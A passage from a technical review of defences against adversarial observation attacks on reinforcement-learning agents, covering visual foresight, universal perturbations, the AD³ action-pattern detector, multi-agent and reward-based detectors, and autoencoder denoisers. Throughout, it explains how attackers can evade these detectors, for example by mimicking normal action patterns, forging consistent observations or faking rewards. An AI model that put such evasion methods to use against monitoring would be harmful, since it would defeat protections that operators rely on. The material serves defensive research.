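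The last example involves no false observations. In *Adversarial Policies*, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to defeat simulated humanoid robots that had already learned their games by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stands up. It falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner loses 86% of the time, compared with 47% against an ordinary blocker. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games, so the harm came from what the runner observed. Because those observations were accurate, comparing them with the true state would reveal nothing wrong.

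Most of the victims coped well with observations that were merely unfamiliar. Gleave's team tested them against opponents that moved at random or lay motionless. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in the blocking game and in sumo wrestling, but 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out.

The researchers then recorded 128 activations in the victim's network at each of 20,000 steps against a normal opponent, and fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions to model which activations are normal. Under this model, the victim's activations were least probable when it played the adversary. Detectors like the ones in the Cagliari study may therefore be able to spot adversarial policies, which Pintor's team suggests as a future test.

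However, the random opponent's activations were only slightly more probable than the adversary's. In humanoid sumo, even the activations for ordinary opponents that the model had not been fitted to were as improbable as those for the random one. A threshold on this score that caught the adversary would probably also flag a harmless opponent moving at random, and in sumo perhaps a normal one. The score separates familiar from unfamiliar opponents quite well, but is little help in identifying which unfamiliar ones are dangerous.

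The adversary also had no reason to keep the victim's activations normal, since it was rewarded only for winning. Gleave's team trained the runner further against its adversary, whose win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

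## Comparing the observed frame with a predicted one

A detector that only measures forecast error, like the ensemble dynamics model, will usually miss a small attack. The forecast is more useful if the agent's policy processes it as well as the observed frame. In 2017, Yen-Chen Lin, Ming-Yu Liu, Min Sun and Jia-Bin Huang built a detector on this idea. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, they describe it as the first defence of neural network policies to use the consistency between successive frames.

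### From forecast to alarm

At each step, a prediction network $G$ takes the last $m$ frames and the $m$ actions that the agent chose, and outputs the frame that should come next:

$$\hat x_t=G(x_{t-m},\dots,x_{t-1};\ a_{t-m},\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The frame that actually arrives, $x_t$, is not among the inputs. The policy then runs twice, once on the predicted frame and once on the observed one. The detection score is the $L_1$ distance between the two action distributions:

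$$D_t=\sum_a\big|\pi(a|\hat x_t)-\pi(a|x_t)\big|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no action in common. When it exceeds the threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the observed one.

The prediction replaces only the newest of the four frames in the policy's input. A DQN outputs action values, so something like a softmax has to convert them to probabilities first.

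The prediction network comes from Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*. An encoder turns the recent frames into a list of 2,048 features $h$, a middle layer combines them with the action $a$, and a decoder draws the next frame from the result. The middle layer computes

$$h'=W_3\,(W_1h\odot W_2a)+b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The action therefore changes how the network uses every feature, and the same picture of Pong leads to one forecast if the agent moves its paddle up and another if it moves down. Training requires only recorded play, with no examples of attacks.

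The table shows how the score works for an agent that can move up, stay or move down. The numbers are all invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Situation | Predicted frame: up, stay, down | Observed frame: up, stay, down | Distance | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.18, 0.06 | 0.08 | No |
| Attack reverses the decision | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 1.40 | Yes |
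| Attack too weak to change the decision | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.28, 0.12 | 0.40 | No |
| Attack tips a near-tie | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.37, 0.29 | 0.06 | No |

In the second row the distance is 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.65 = 1.40, so the detector raises an alarm and the agent moves up, the action chosen from the predicted frame. The detector misses the weak attack, but an agent that takes its most probable action moves up anyway. It also misses the attack on the near-tie, which changes the action from "up" to "stay". This probably does little harm, since the policy gave the two actions nearly equal probabilities.

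### Why actions reveal more than pixels

Suppose an attacker changes each of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 × 84 frame by 0.003. The squared differences add up to about 0.06. If there is no attack but the predicted frame omits an object that covers four pixels and differs from the background by 0.5, the squared error is 1.0, about 16 times as large. A pixel detector that tolerates such prediction errors would miss the attack.

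If an object missing from the predicted frame is irrelevant to the game, its absence may hardly affect the policy's output, but the adversarial perturbation affects it strongly because the attacker chose the perturbation to do so. A harmful attack has to change the action distribution for the observed frame, so it escapes detection only if that change stays below the threshold or the distribution for the predicted frame changes similarly.

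*BadWAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robot models that output both an action and a forecast of the future. Failed episodes tended to have larger shifts in the action than successful ones, but shifts in the predicted future were similar in both.

### The Atari tests

Lin, Liu, Sun and Huang trained DQN agents on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. To train the predictor, they recorded one million frames per game while the agents played with 30% random actions. They attacked the agents with FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM much like projected gradient descent, and the Carlini-Wagner method. Each attack could change a pixel by at most 0.003, about three quarters of one grey level. In the main test, the attacker altered each frame with probability one half, and the agent played each game five times.

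The researchers compared their detector with three others from image classification, all of which judge one frame at a time:

- *Feature squeezing* smooths the frame with a small median filter and checks whether the policy's output changes.
- The autoencoder has the same architecture as the frame predictor, without the layer that takes in the action.
- The dropout detector switches off a random 20% of the units in one part of the policy network, processes each frame 30 times, and treats variation in the output as a sign of attack.

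Feature squeezing is the method most similar to visual foresight, since it also compares a policy's outputs on two inputs. But its second input is a filtered copy of the suspect frame, which may still contain some of the adversarial perturbation.

The paper counted only altered frames that changed the agent's action as positives, because including failed attempts could make a detector look unreasonably good. One way this could happen is through higher *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose half the frames are altered and one alteration in five changes the action. A program that raises an alarm on every frame has a precision of 50% if every altered frame counts as a positive, but 10% if only those that changed the action count.

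The rule also happens to suit this detector. It counts a frame as positive only if the policy acts differently on it than it would have on the clean frame, which is nearly what the detector measures. A detector that flagged a failed attack would get no credit for it. *Recall* here is therefore the share of these positives that the detector flags, not the true-positive rate over all attacked observations.

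Visual foresight outperformed the other three detectors in all five games and under all three attacks. The paper shows this with precision-recall curves, which depend on how common attacks are. If half the frames were adversarial, a precision and recall of 95% would still mean a false-positive rate of 5%. The curves therefore don't establish that the detector would raise few enough false alarms to be left running in ordinary play.

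In a separate test, the researchers measured how well the agent's response to an alarm worked as they varied the share of attacked steps from none to all. The agent kept most of its score even when a large share of the steps were attacked. Taking a random action after each alarm worked much less well, so the benefit came from using the predicted frame and not just from ignoring the suspect one.

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes an independent re-implementation of the defence that uses three past frames and a threshold of 0.01 on a difference in action values. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.01, an undefended DQN agent lost every Pong game 21–0, while the defended agent won every game 21–0. The defended agent kept its perfect score at budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, although universal perturbations were much more effective against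 it. In Freeway, FGSM cut the undefended agent's return from 34 to 0, and the defence restored it to about 33. Without an attacker, the defended agent scored 32 instead of 34, probably because of false alarms.

### When the forecast is wrong

Lin, Liu, Sun and Huang used the game Pong to measure how detection depends on the quality of the prediction. They ran the detector with six versions of the predictor, saved after between 40,000 and 640,000 training iterations. With versions that had a lower mean squared error in pixels, the detector identified attacks better, as measured by mean average precision, which summarizes the curve of precision against recall in one number. Because they tested only six versions in one simple game, the results don't establish how accurate a predictor has to be elsewhere.

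Average pixel error may also be the wrong measure. Oh and colleagues found that their network had difficulty predicting small objects such as the bullets in Space Invaders, because a missing bullet adds very little to the squared error that training minimises. Yet that bullet may strongly affect which action the policy chooses. Comparing the policy's actions on the two frames makes the detector tolerant of forecasting errors that don't affect those actions, but it can't distinguish errors that do from an attack.

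Chance events cause the same problem. In Seaquest, new objects enter from the left or the right at random, so a predictor cannot reliably forecast the side. Suppose an enemy appears on the left but the predicted frame shows nothing there. The policy's action distributions for the two frames differ, and the detector raises a false alarm. The agent then acts on the predicted frame, which lacks the enemy. A self-driving car with this rule could ignore a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly. The 2017 paper recommends the method only for games and controlled physical settings, where an accurate predictor is feasible.

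A predictor with limited memory also makes predictable mistakes. The enemies in Space Invaders stay still for several steps before they move, so a network that receives only the last four frames can't predict when they will move next. Oh and colleagues found that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames, predicted these moves better but positioned objects less precisely. In one case it misplaced an object by a pixel or two, leaving it in a corridor when it should have reached a crossroad. The object then went the wrong way, and within a few frames the forecast was entirely different from the game.

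During a long attack, the predictor can use either the observed frames, which may be altered, or its own earlier predictions, which contain no attack but drift away from the game as small errors compound. Visual foresight uses the observed frames. In tests on three games with attacks on 200 consecutive frames, the distance between the action distributions tracked the attacked periods well.

### Can the attacker corrupt the forecast?

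None of the attackers in these tests knew about the detector. Lin, Liu, Sun and Huang argue that knowing about it would help an attacker less than one might expect, because the agent has already stored the past frames in memory. At time $t$ the attacker can alter $x_t$ but not the earlier frames the predictor uses. To influence the prediction, an attacker has to start $m$ frames earlier, and the additional altered frames should make the attack easier to detect.

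They also considered an attacker who designs the past frames so that the predictor outputs an adversarial frame for the policy. The action distributions for the observed and predicted frames would then favour the same bad action, and the detector would miss the attack. They responded that they knew of no frame predictor that could produce adversarial examples for another network.

The experiments support only part of this argument. The 200-frame attacks also altered all the stored frames, so the tests showed that perturbations aimed at the policy do limited harm to the predictor. The researchers never tested a perturbation aimed at the predictor or measured how much easier the additional frames would make it to detect an attacker.

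Starting early seems to require little extra effort from the attacker. With three past frames, the attack has to begin only a fifth of a second sooner, and the attackers in these tests were already altering at least half of all frames. The claim about memory also depends on the attacker's access. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* points out that FGSM computes a new change for the whole stack of frames at every step, which requires rewriting frames the agent has already stored. An attacker with that much access could also change the predictor's inputs. The argument applies better to attackers who can only alter frames as they arrive.

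Later work also gives reason to doubt that the predictor stays reliable under attack. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) made modern video-generating models produce badly degraded predictions of future frames by making imperceptible changes to a single starting image. However, these models differ in kind from the Atari predictor, and degrading a prediction is easier than steering it towards a chosen frame.

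But the attacker may only need to ruin the forecast. If the predicted frame is nonsense, the two action distributions will probably differ, so the detector will raise an alarm and the agent will act on the predicted frame. The attack is then detected, but the attacker still has some control over what the agent does.

### World models and diffusion models

Some newer agents already contain a predictor. A *world model* is a learned simulator that compresses observations into a short internal description and predicts how that description changes with the agent's actions. DreamerV3, for example, keeps a summary $h_t$ of the past. From this it predicts a distribution over the next description, $p(z_t|h_t)$, and it revises the prediction to $q(z_t|h_t,x_t)$ when the observation arrives. The KL divergence between them,

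$$D_t=\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big],$$

is called *surprise*. It compares prediction with observation, as visual foresight does, but makes no reference to the policy.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to choose among several sensors. When surprise is abnormally high, the agent relies on a subset of sensors that keeps it low. For agents with a single camera, the paper uses a simpler score, the model's error in reconstructing the current image without its history. If that error reaches five standard deviations from its normal average, the agent ignores the image and acts on its own predicted state.

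Ignoring images for long leads to the drift described above. Zollicoffer and colleagues correct it by resetting the agent's internal state to match the first image the agent accepts again. In a simulated driving task on a four-lane road, their single-camera agent got the highest scores under every kind of corruption tested. For all the methods compared, corrupting a larger share of the images generally harmed performance more than corrupting each image more heavily.

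These tests used random noise, glare, blocked views and similar faults, not attacks. A small optimised perturbation could easily stay under a threshold of five standard deviations on pixel error, and the comparison leaves out the policy, which would amplify the perturbation's effect. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) derives its threshold from how far observations depart from the distribution that the model predicts, so the threshold need not be set by hand, but this method is also meant to detect changes in the environment, not attacks.

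Some defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, to repair every observation, whether or not an attack has been detected. One of them, the Diffusion Model-Based Predictor (DMBP), reconstructs the true state from the observed one and the recent history before the policy runs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it with PPO agents in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. In Pong, a projected gradient descent attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced the return from 21.0 to −21.0, but with DMBP the return under attack was 20.8. On a simulated highway, a standard attack reduced the return from 23.3 to 2.7, and DMBP raised it to 16.8.

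Repairing every observation removes the need for an alarm threshold, but the method still needs tuning. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), DMBP's users have to set the number of diffusion steps by hand to match the size and type of the noise. But a defender doesn't know in advance how large an attack will be.

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, also use a diffusion model to clean Atari frames, and theirs doesn't need to know the perturbation budget. For smaller problems they replace the single forecast with a set $M_t$ of possible true states, much like the list that the cautious grid agent of Venkatesh and colleagues keeps:

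$$M_{t+1}=\{s':\ p(s'|s,a_t)>0\ \text{for some } s\in M_t\}\cap B(\tilde s_{t+1})$$

The first part contains every state that the agent could have reached. The second, $B(\tilde s_{t+1})$, contains every state that the attacker could have disguised as the new observation within the budget. Sun and Zheng use the intersection of these sets to choose cautious actions, but it could also be used to detect attacks. If the transition model is correct and the intersection is empty, the attacker must have exceeded the assumed budget. This test would never raise a false alarm, but it would miss every attack that stays within the budget and fits the history.

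All of these methods have trouble with false observations that are consistent with earlier ones. Sun and colleagues used realistic observations of this kind to defeat DMBP and the other defences they tested. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that a world model's surprise score can catch isolated altered frames but works poorly when the alterations are consistent over time.

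Comparing the image with something other than earlier images from the same camera makes it harder for an attacker to forge consistent observations. *AD²* (2026) describes a classifier for self-driving cars that checks for inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping views as well as between successive frames. Unlike visual foresight, it learns from labelled examples. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares a robot's camera image with readings from the sensors that measure its body's position. This requires no prediction, but it assumes that the attacker can't tamper with those sensors, and their readings may be of little help in detecting a false object elsewhere in the image.

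## Detecting attacks from the agent's actions and returns

A false observation does harm only by changing the agent's actions, so a harmful attack should show up in those actions and later in the agent's rewards. A detector can look for these effects without examining the image. Buse Tekgul, Shelly Wang, Samuel Marchal and N. Asokan built such a detector in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They also showed why one might be needed by demonstrating a form of attack that visual foresight often failed to undo.

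### One perturbation for every observation

FGSM computes a new change for each observation, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern $r$ prepared in advance. It has to satisfy

$$\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_a Q(s+r,a)\ne\arg\max_a Q(s,a)\ \text{ for almost every } s.$$

The attacker in the study has white-box access, records one episode of the agent's play, and looks for a pattern that changes the action in 95% of the recorded states. This preparation takes between 5 seconds and a little over 2 minutes. Adding the pattern to an observation takes about 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds for computing an FGSM perturbation.

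Tekgul and colleagues classify FGSM as too slow for real-time use because the agent needs only 0.4 to 0.9 milliseconds to choose an action. That standard seems too strict for these games, in which the agent chooses an action once every 67 milliseconds. A better objection is that FGSM has to rewrite frames the agent has already stored.

The study tests three universal attacks. UAP-S adds a different pattern to each of the four frames in the input. UAP-O adds the same pattern to all four, so an attacker can alter each frame as it arrives without changing stored frames. OSFW(U) averages the policy's gradients over the recorded states. It is a variant of OSFW, an older attack that has to freeze the game for 5 to 7 seconds in every episode to compute a new pattern.

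The attacks targeted DQN, PPO and A2C agents (A2C is a close relative of A3C), each trained on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. With a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, every attack destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. UAP-S needed a budget of only 0.004 to cut the return of all nine agents by more than half, while random noise of the same size caused no significant drop. Simulated walking robots were harder to fool and required budgets of about 0.2. The researchers attribute this to their method, which lowers the estimated value of the robot's situation but doesn't necessarily make the robot choose a worse action.

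Universal attacks target robots as well as old video games. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises a single image patch to attack robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The patch is meant to work across time steps, viewpoints and scenes, wherever it appears in the picture.

### The effect on visual foresight

Tekgul's team defended the DQN agents with visual foresight, which compares the policy's output on the observed frame with its output on a predicted one. The table shows the average return over ten episodes with this defence. Without it, every attack left the agent with a return between −21 and −19 in Pong and between 0 and 4 in Freeway.

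| Attack | Pong, budget 0.01 | Pong, 0.02 | Pong, 0.05 | Freeway, budget 0.01 | Freeway, 0.02 | Freeway, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| OSFW | −19.7 | −19.7 | −20.0 | 24.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| UAP-S | 0.7 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 22.9 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| UAP-O | 0.4 | 5.3 | −14.1 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −20.5 | −21.0 | 20.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

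In Pong, visual foresight did not help against the two universal attacks that average gradients, and it recovered only part of the return against the other two universal attacks. The paper's only explanation is that the defence depends on the accuracy of the frame predictor and on a threshold fixed in advance. The threshold may explain why UAP-S did less damage at a perturbation size of 0.05 than at 0.01 in both games, since a larger perturbation changes the action distribution more and is easier to detect.

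The paper doesn't explain why FGSM failed completely while OSFW(U) succeeded. The predictor may treat a fixed pattern, such as OSFW(U)'s, as part of the background. A pattern present in every past frame could reappear in the predicted frame, and the policy would then make the same mistake on both the predicted and observed frames. FGSM's pattern changes from frame to frame, so the predictor is unlikely to reproduce it. The experiments don't test this explanation.

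Robust training failed differently. A robustly trained agent kept a perfect Pong score against all five attacks at 0.01, but at 0.02 its average return against them was between −14.6 and −21.

### Learning which action follows which

The detector in the same paper, the *Action Distribution Divergence Detector* (AD³), relies on the fact that an agent's probability of taking a particular action after its previous one varies little from episode to episode. A Pong paddle that is moving up, for instance, usually keeps moving up for a while. An attack that keeps changing the agent's decisions disrupts this pattern.

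Before deployment, the agent plays 12 clean episodes. AD³ records the actions and estimates $p(a'|a)$, the probability that action $a'$ follows action $a$. During a later episode it keeps the same kind of count, $\hat p_t(a'|a)$, for the actions so far, and computes the KL divergence between the two records. One way to write this is

$$D_t=\sum_a \hat p_t(a)\sum_{a'}\hat p_t(a'|a)\,\ln\frac{\hat p_t(a'|a)}{p(a'|a)},$$

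where $\hat p_t(a)$ is the share of steps on which the agent took action $a$.

To set the threshold, the agent plays another 24 clean episodes, and AD³ takes a high percentile of all the divergences in them, between the 90th and the 100th depending on the game and agent. It ignores the first $t_1$ steps of every episode, when the counts are still too small to be stable. After that it watches a window of $t_2$ steps and raises an alarm if the divergence is above the threshold for enough of the window. (The paper's wording could also mean that the divergence must exceed the threshold by a certain percentage, but the settings it lists, from 0.6 to 1.0, make more sense as a share of the window.)

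Take an agent with two actions, up and down. In clean play it repeats its last action 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time. An attack makes it dither, so that it now switches 40% of the time. It still moves up on half the steps and down on the other half, and a detector that only counted actions would find nothing unusual. The divergence is

$$D=0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx 0.31.$$

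A clean episode with a switching rate of 12% would score about 0.002. A threshold of 0.05 easily separates the two.

Clean and attacked episodes are not easy to tell apart after ten steps. A clean episode normally has one switch by then, but about one in eighty has at least four, which gives a score of roughly 0.31 by chance. If each action depends only on the one before, random variation produces an average divergence of about $k(k-1)/(2t)$ after $t$ steps of clean play by an agent with $k$ actions. For Breakout, which has four actions, this average is 0.1 after 60 steps and 0.015 after 400. A detector that waits longer can therefore use a lower threshold.

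### How well AD³ worked, and how long it took

AD³ classifies whole episodes rather than single observations. The table gives its precision and recall (the share of attacked episodes it detected) over ten episodes at a budget of 0.01.

| Game | Agent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN, A2C, PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | DQN | 1.0 | 0.8 for FGSM, otherwise 1.0 |
| Freeway | A2C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
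| Freeway | PPO | 1.0 | 0.5 for OSFW, 0.6 for OSFW(U), otherwise 1.0 |
| Breakout | DQN | 0.2 for OSFW(U), otherwise 0.7 | 0.2 for OSFW(U), otherwise 1.0 |
| Breakout | A2C | 1.0 | 0.8 for UAP-S, otherwise 1.0 |
| Breakout | PPO | 1.0 for FGSM, otherwise 0.8 | 1.0 |

The paper reports precision instead of a false-positive rate. If the test used as many clean episodes as attacked ones, a precision of 0.7 with full recall means that AD³ raised an alarm in about four out of ten clean Breakout games. The perfect scores are uncertain because ten clean episodes without an alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26% per episode. The paper also lists separate "optimal" settings for each game and agent, so an operator who has to choose settings before seeing an attack will probably do worse.

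In Pong, the PPO agent's detector skipped 400 steps and then watched a window of 200. An alarm came after about 600 steps, or 40 seconds of play, which is long enough to lose many points. In Breakout, an agent under attack can lose within 112 steps, so the researchers cut the two periods to 60 and 40 steps. The shorter periods caused the false alarms shown in the table.

AD³ also reacts slowly to an attack that starts late, because it counts actions from the start of the episode. Suppose the two-action agent plays normally for 1,000 steps before the attack begins. After 250 attacked steps, its overall switching rate has risen only from 10% to 16%, and the divergence is 0.017. The divergence reaches the threshold of 0.05 after about 550 attacked steps. Counting only the actions in a recent window would shorten the delay, but the divergence would vary more in clean play because it would be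 based on fewer actions.

Tekgul and colleagues also measured how often the DQN agent lost at Pong when the game was suspended as soon as AD³ raised an alarm. The agent lost no games under any of the five attacks, at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02. With visual foresight instead of AD³, it lost every game under OSFW and OSFW(U). A suspended game counts as not lost whatever the score, so the AD³ result shows that the alarm came before the game ended, not that the agent played well. Tekgul and colleagues suggest combining AD³ with a defence that restores performance.

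### Normal patterns at the wrong moment

AD³ works best against attackers who alter every observation. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could avoid detection by attacking less often, though this would do less damage, or by altering only a few observations to steer the agent towards a chosen state. If a quarter of the two-action agent's steps followed the attacked pattern, its switching rate would be 17.5% and the divergence 0.026, about half the threshold. Wu and colleagues list the same two weaknesses in their survey, along with false alarms in short tasks.

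The missed attacks in Freeway were mostly harmless. OSFW(U) changed as few as 20% to 30% of the PPO agent's actions in some episodes, and the return stayed high. However, an attack that changes few actions can still do damage. In Breakout, the researchers report an effective OSFW(U) attack that changed a similar share of actions and that AD³ often missed.

An attacker could also imitate the normal pattern. Suppose an attack reverses every move of the two-action agent, so that it moves down whenever it would have moved up, and up whenever it would have moved down. The agent still switches actions on 10% of its steps, so the divergence is exactly zero, yet the paddle moves away from the ball throughout the game. AD³ can't detect this because it has no information about the ball. None of the five attacks in the study was similar.

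A detector can close this gap if it knows which actions suit the situation, but it then needs a view of the situation that the attacker hasn't altered. Teams of agents sometimes have one. In 2023, Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had each agent predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. If the prediction gives action $a$ the probability $p_t(a)$ and the teammate takes $a_t$, the score for that step is

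$$z_t=\ln\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}.$$

The most probable action scores 0. If the observer expects "up" with probability 0.95 and "down" with probability 0.05, and the teammate moves down, the score is $\ln(0.05/0.95)\approx-2.9$. If both actions seemed equally likely, either one scores 0, so the observer's uncertainty doesn't lower the teammate's score. The detector averages the scores over a window and raises an alarm when the average falls too low.

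Kazari and colleagues tested this in two StarCraft battles, a chase game and a food-gathering game. Against an attack on the victim's observations, the AUC was 0.999 in both battles, 0.960 in the chase and 0.873 in the food game. In the larger battle, where an episode can last 150 steps, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average with a false-positive rate close to zero.

Longer windows often made detection faster. The average over a short window is noisy, so the operator has to set a stricter alarm threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and an attack then takes longer to trigger the alarm. But a long window can delay detection when the attack starts in the middle of an episode, because the window still contains normal actions from before the attack.

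They also trained an attacker that knew the detector and was rewarded both for hurting the team and for looking normal. In most of the games, it could stay hidden only by doing much less damage. In the food game, however, it did as much harm as the strongest attack and was detected only about 20% of the time. The researchers suggest this may be because teammates see too little of each other's situation, or because the task requires such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

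Robots usually choose motor forces from a continuous range. For such actions, *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) predicts a Gaussian distribution, and the score becomes minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the action and the prediction. If the prediction is right, the score for an action with $d$ coordinates always has mean $-d/2$ and variance $d/2$, even though the expected action changes at every step. The detector can therefore run CUSUM on the score using the same no-attack mean at every step. It checks for shifts in both directions, because actions that match the prediction too closely are also unusual.

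The detector had AUCs of 0.993 or more against the most damaging attack, which changes the victim's actions directly. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, but their own figures don't fully support this. In the game World Comm, random actions by the victim reduced the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, while the most damaging attack reduced it to 26.7. The random actions did about two thirds as much damage as that attack, but the detector's AUC against them was only 0.677.

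### Rewards below expectation

The agent's rewards are another source of information about the true state, as long as they reach it by a channel the attacker can't alter. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, use them in the *Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy* (MLAH). The *advantage* measures how much better or worse things went than the agent expected. In its simplest form it is

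$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

If an agent earns 1 point per step with $\gamma=0.99$ and expects that to continue, $V$ is 100 and the advantage is $1+99-100=0$. If a bad action leaves it in a state with a value of 80, the advantage is $1+79.2-100=-19.8$. The method usually smooths the advantage over several steps.

MLAH contains two sub-policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks. A third policy, the *master*, chooses which sub-policy acts next, using only the recent advantage estimated for each. Choosing the sub-policy for attacks counts as detecting an attack. All three policies keep learning while the agent runs, but each sub-policy learns only from the steps on which it acted. This is meant to keep false observations out of the normal sub-policy's training data, so MLAH is intended for agents that continue to learn after deployment. It needs no examples of attacks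 beforehand.

Havens and colleagues first tested two sub-policies with a master that was told when an attack was under way, so their results show the benefit of perfect detection rather than how well MLAH detects attacks. When normal and attacked periods lasted 200 steps each on average, an agent trained with ordinary PPO reached 47% of the normal return in tests without an attacker, while an agent with two sub-policies reached 99%. When the condition changed every second step on average, the figures were 79% and 95%.

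The main evidence for the learned master is a plot from a task in which a cart balances a pole. The attack ran for 5,000 steps, stopped for 10,000, and then repeated. After an initial learning period, the master used one sub-policy during the attacks and the other between them, with few exceptions. The paper gives no true-positive or false-positive rate for this test. The attacks added random noise or a random bias to the observations and were not optimised against the policy.

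The pole task is also a weak test of whether rewards can be used to detect an attack. The agent earns the same reward on every step until the pole falls, so most changes in the advantage must come from $V$, which the agent computes from observations the attacker controls. The master may therefore have been reacting largely to how noisy observations changed the value estimate. A careful attacker could choose observations that keep that estimate steady.

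Over time, the rewards limit what such an attacker can hide. If the agent in the earlier example stops earning points while the false observations keep $V$ at 100, the advantage is $0+99-100=-1$ on every step. To bring it back to zero, the attacker would have to make the situation look steadily better or show the agent a situation as bad as its actual rewards. Havens and colleagues consider this especially hard or infeasible, but they didn't test it.

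All of this depends on honest rewards, and the paper assumes that the attacker can't change them. An attacker who could would only have to supply

$$\tilde r_t=V(\tilde s_t)-\gamma V(\tilde s_{t+1}),$$

where $\tilde s$ is the false observation, and the advantage would be zero at every step. In a video game the score comes from the console, separately from the altered image. A robot may compute its reward from the same camera that the attacker has compromised, and many deployed agents receive no reward signal at all.

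Rewards can arrive late even when no one has tampered with them. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that the master can react only after the agent gets an unexpected result, and that the master may need long attacks to learn from. In Pong, the reward is zero until someone scores, so a detector that relied on rewards alone could not detect an attack before the agent lost its first point.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are also noisy, which makes monitoring them slower and less stable. If an attack lowers the average return per episode by half a standard deviation, a simple test needs about 87 episodes to detect it 99% of the time with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the drop is five standard deviations, the test needs only one episode.

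A better statistical test can detect a fall in reward sooner. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) use the rewards within each episode instead of only their total, and account for the dependence between them and their unequal variances. They set the false-alarm rate by resampling recorded episodes. In simulated control tasks, their test was more powerful than standard ones at detecting changes to the environment, often by orders of magnitude. None of these changes were attacks, and a fall in reward looks much the same whether the cause is an attacker or a mechanical fault such as a worn joint.

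## Detecting and repairing altered observations in simulated robots

An alarm based on rewards comes after the damage, and it doesn't give the agent a better observation to act on. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that checks each observation as it arrives and leaves the agent's policy unchanged. When the detector flags an observation, a second network, the *denoiser*, estimates the clean observation, and the policy acts on that estimate.

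The agents are simulated robots, and their observations are lists of 11 to 376 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of images.

### Two autoencoders with different training data

The detector and the denoiser are both *variational autoencoders*. The encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, the network samples the compressed code $z_t$ from it, and the decoder rebuilds the input from $z_t$. Xiong and colleagues built both from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry a summary of earlier steps forward. The same joint angle can therefore count as normal in one phase of a stride and abnormal in another.

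Training the detector maximises

$$L_{\text{det}}=\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(o_t\,|\,z_t,h^z_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\,|\,o_t,h^o_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{pr}(z_t)\big],$$

where $q$ is the encoder, $p$ is the decoder, and $h^o_t$ and $h^z_t$ are their running summaries. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the code close to a reference distribution $\mathrm{pr}$, which limits how much detail the code can carry and makes it harder for the network to copy whatever it receives. Usually $\mathrm{pr}$ is a fixed Gaussian centred on zero. Here the network learns its mean, an idea borrowed from a detector for robots that feed people.

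If $o'_t$ is the reconstruction, the detector raises an alarm when the largest error in any coordinate exceeds a threshold:

$$D_t=\max_i\,|o_{t,i}-o'_{t,i}|>\tau$$

Averaging the error over all the numbers in an observation would make errors in just a few of them hard to notice. In Humanoid, where each observation has 376 numbers, an error of 0.15 in one number adds only 0.0004 to the average.

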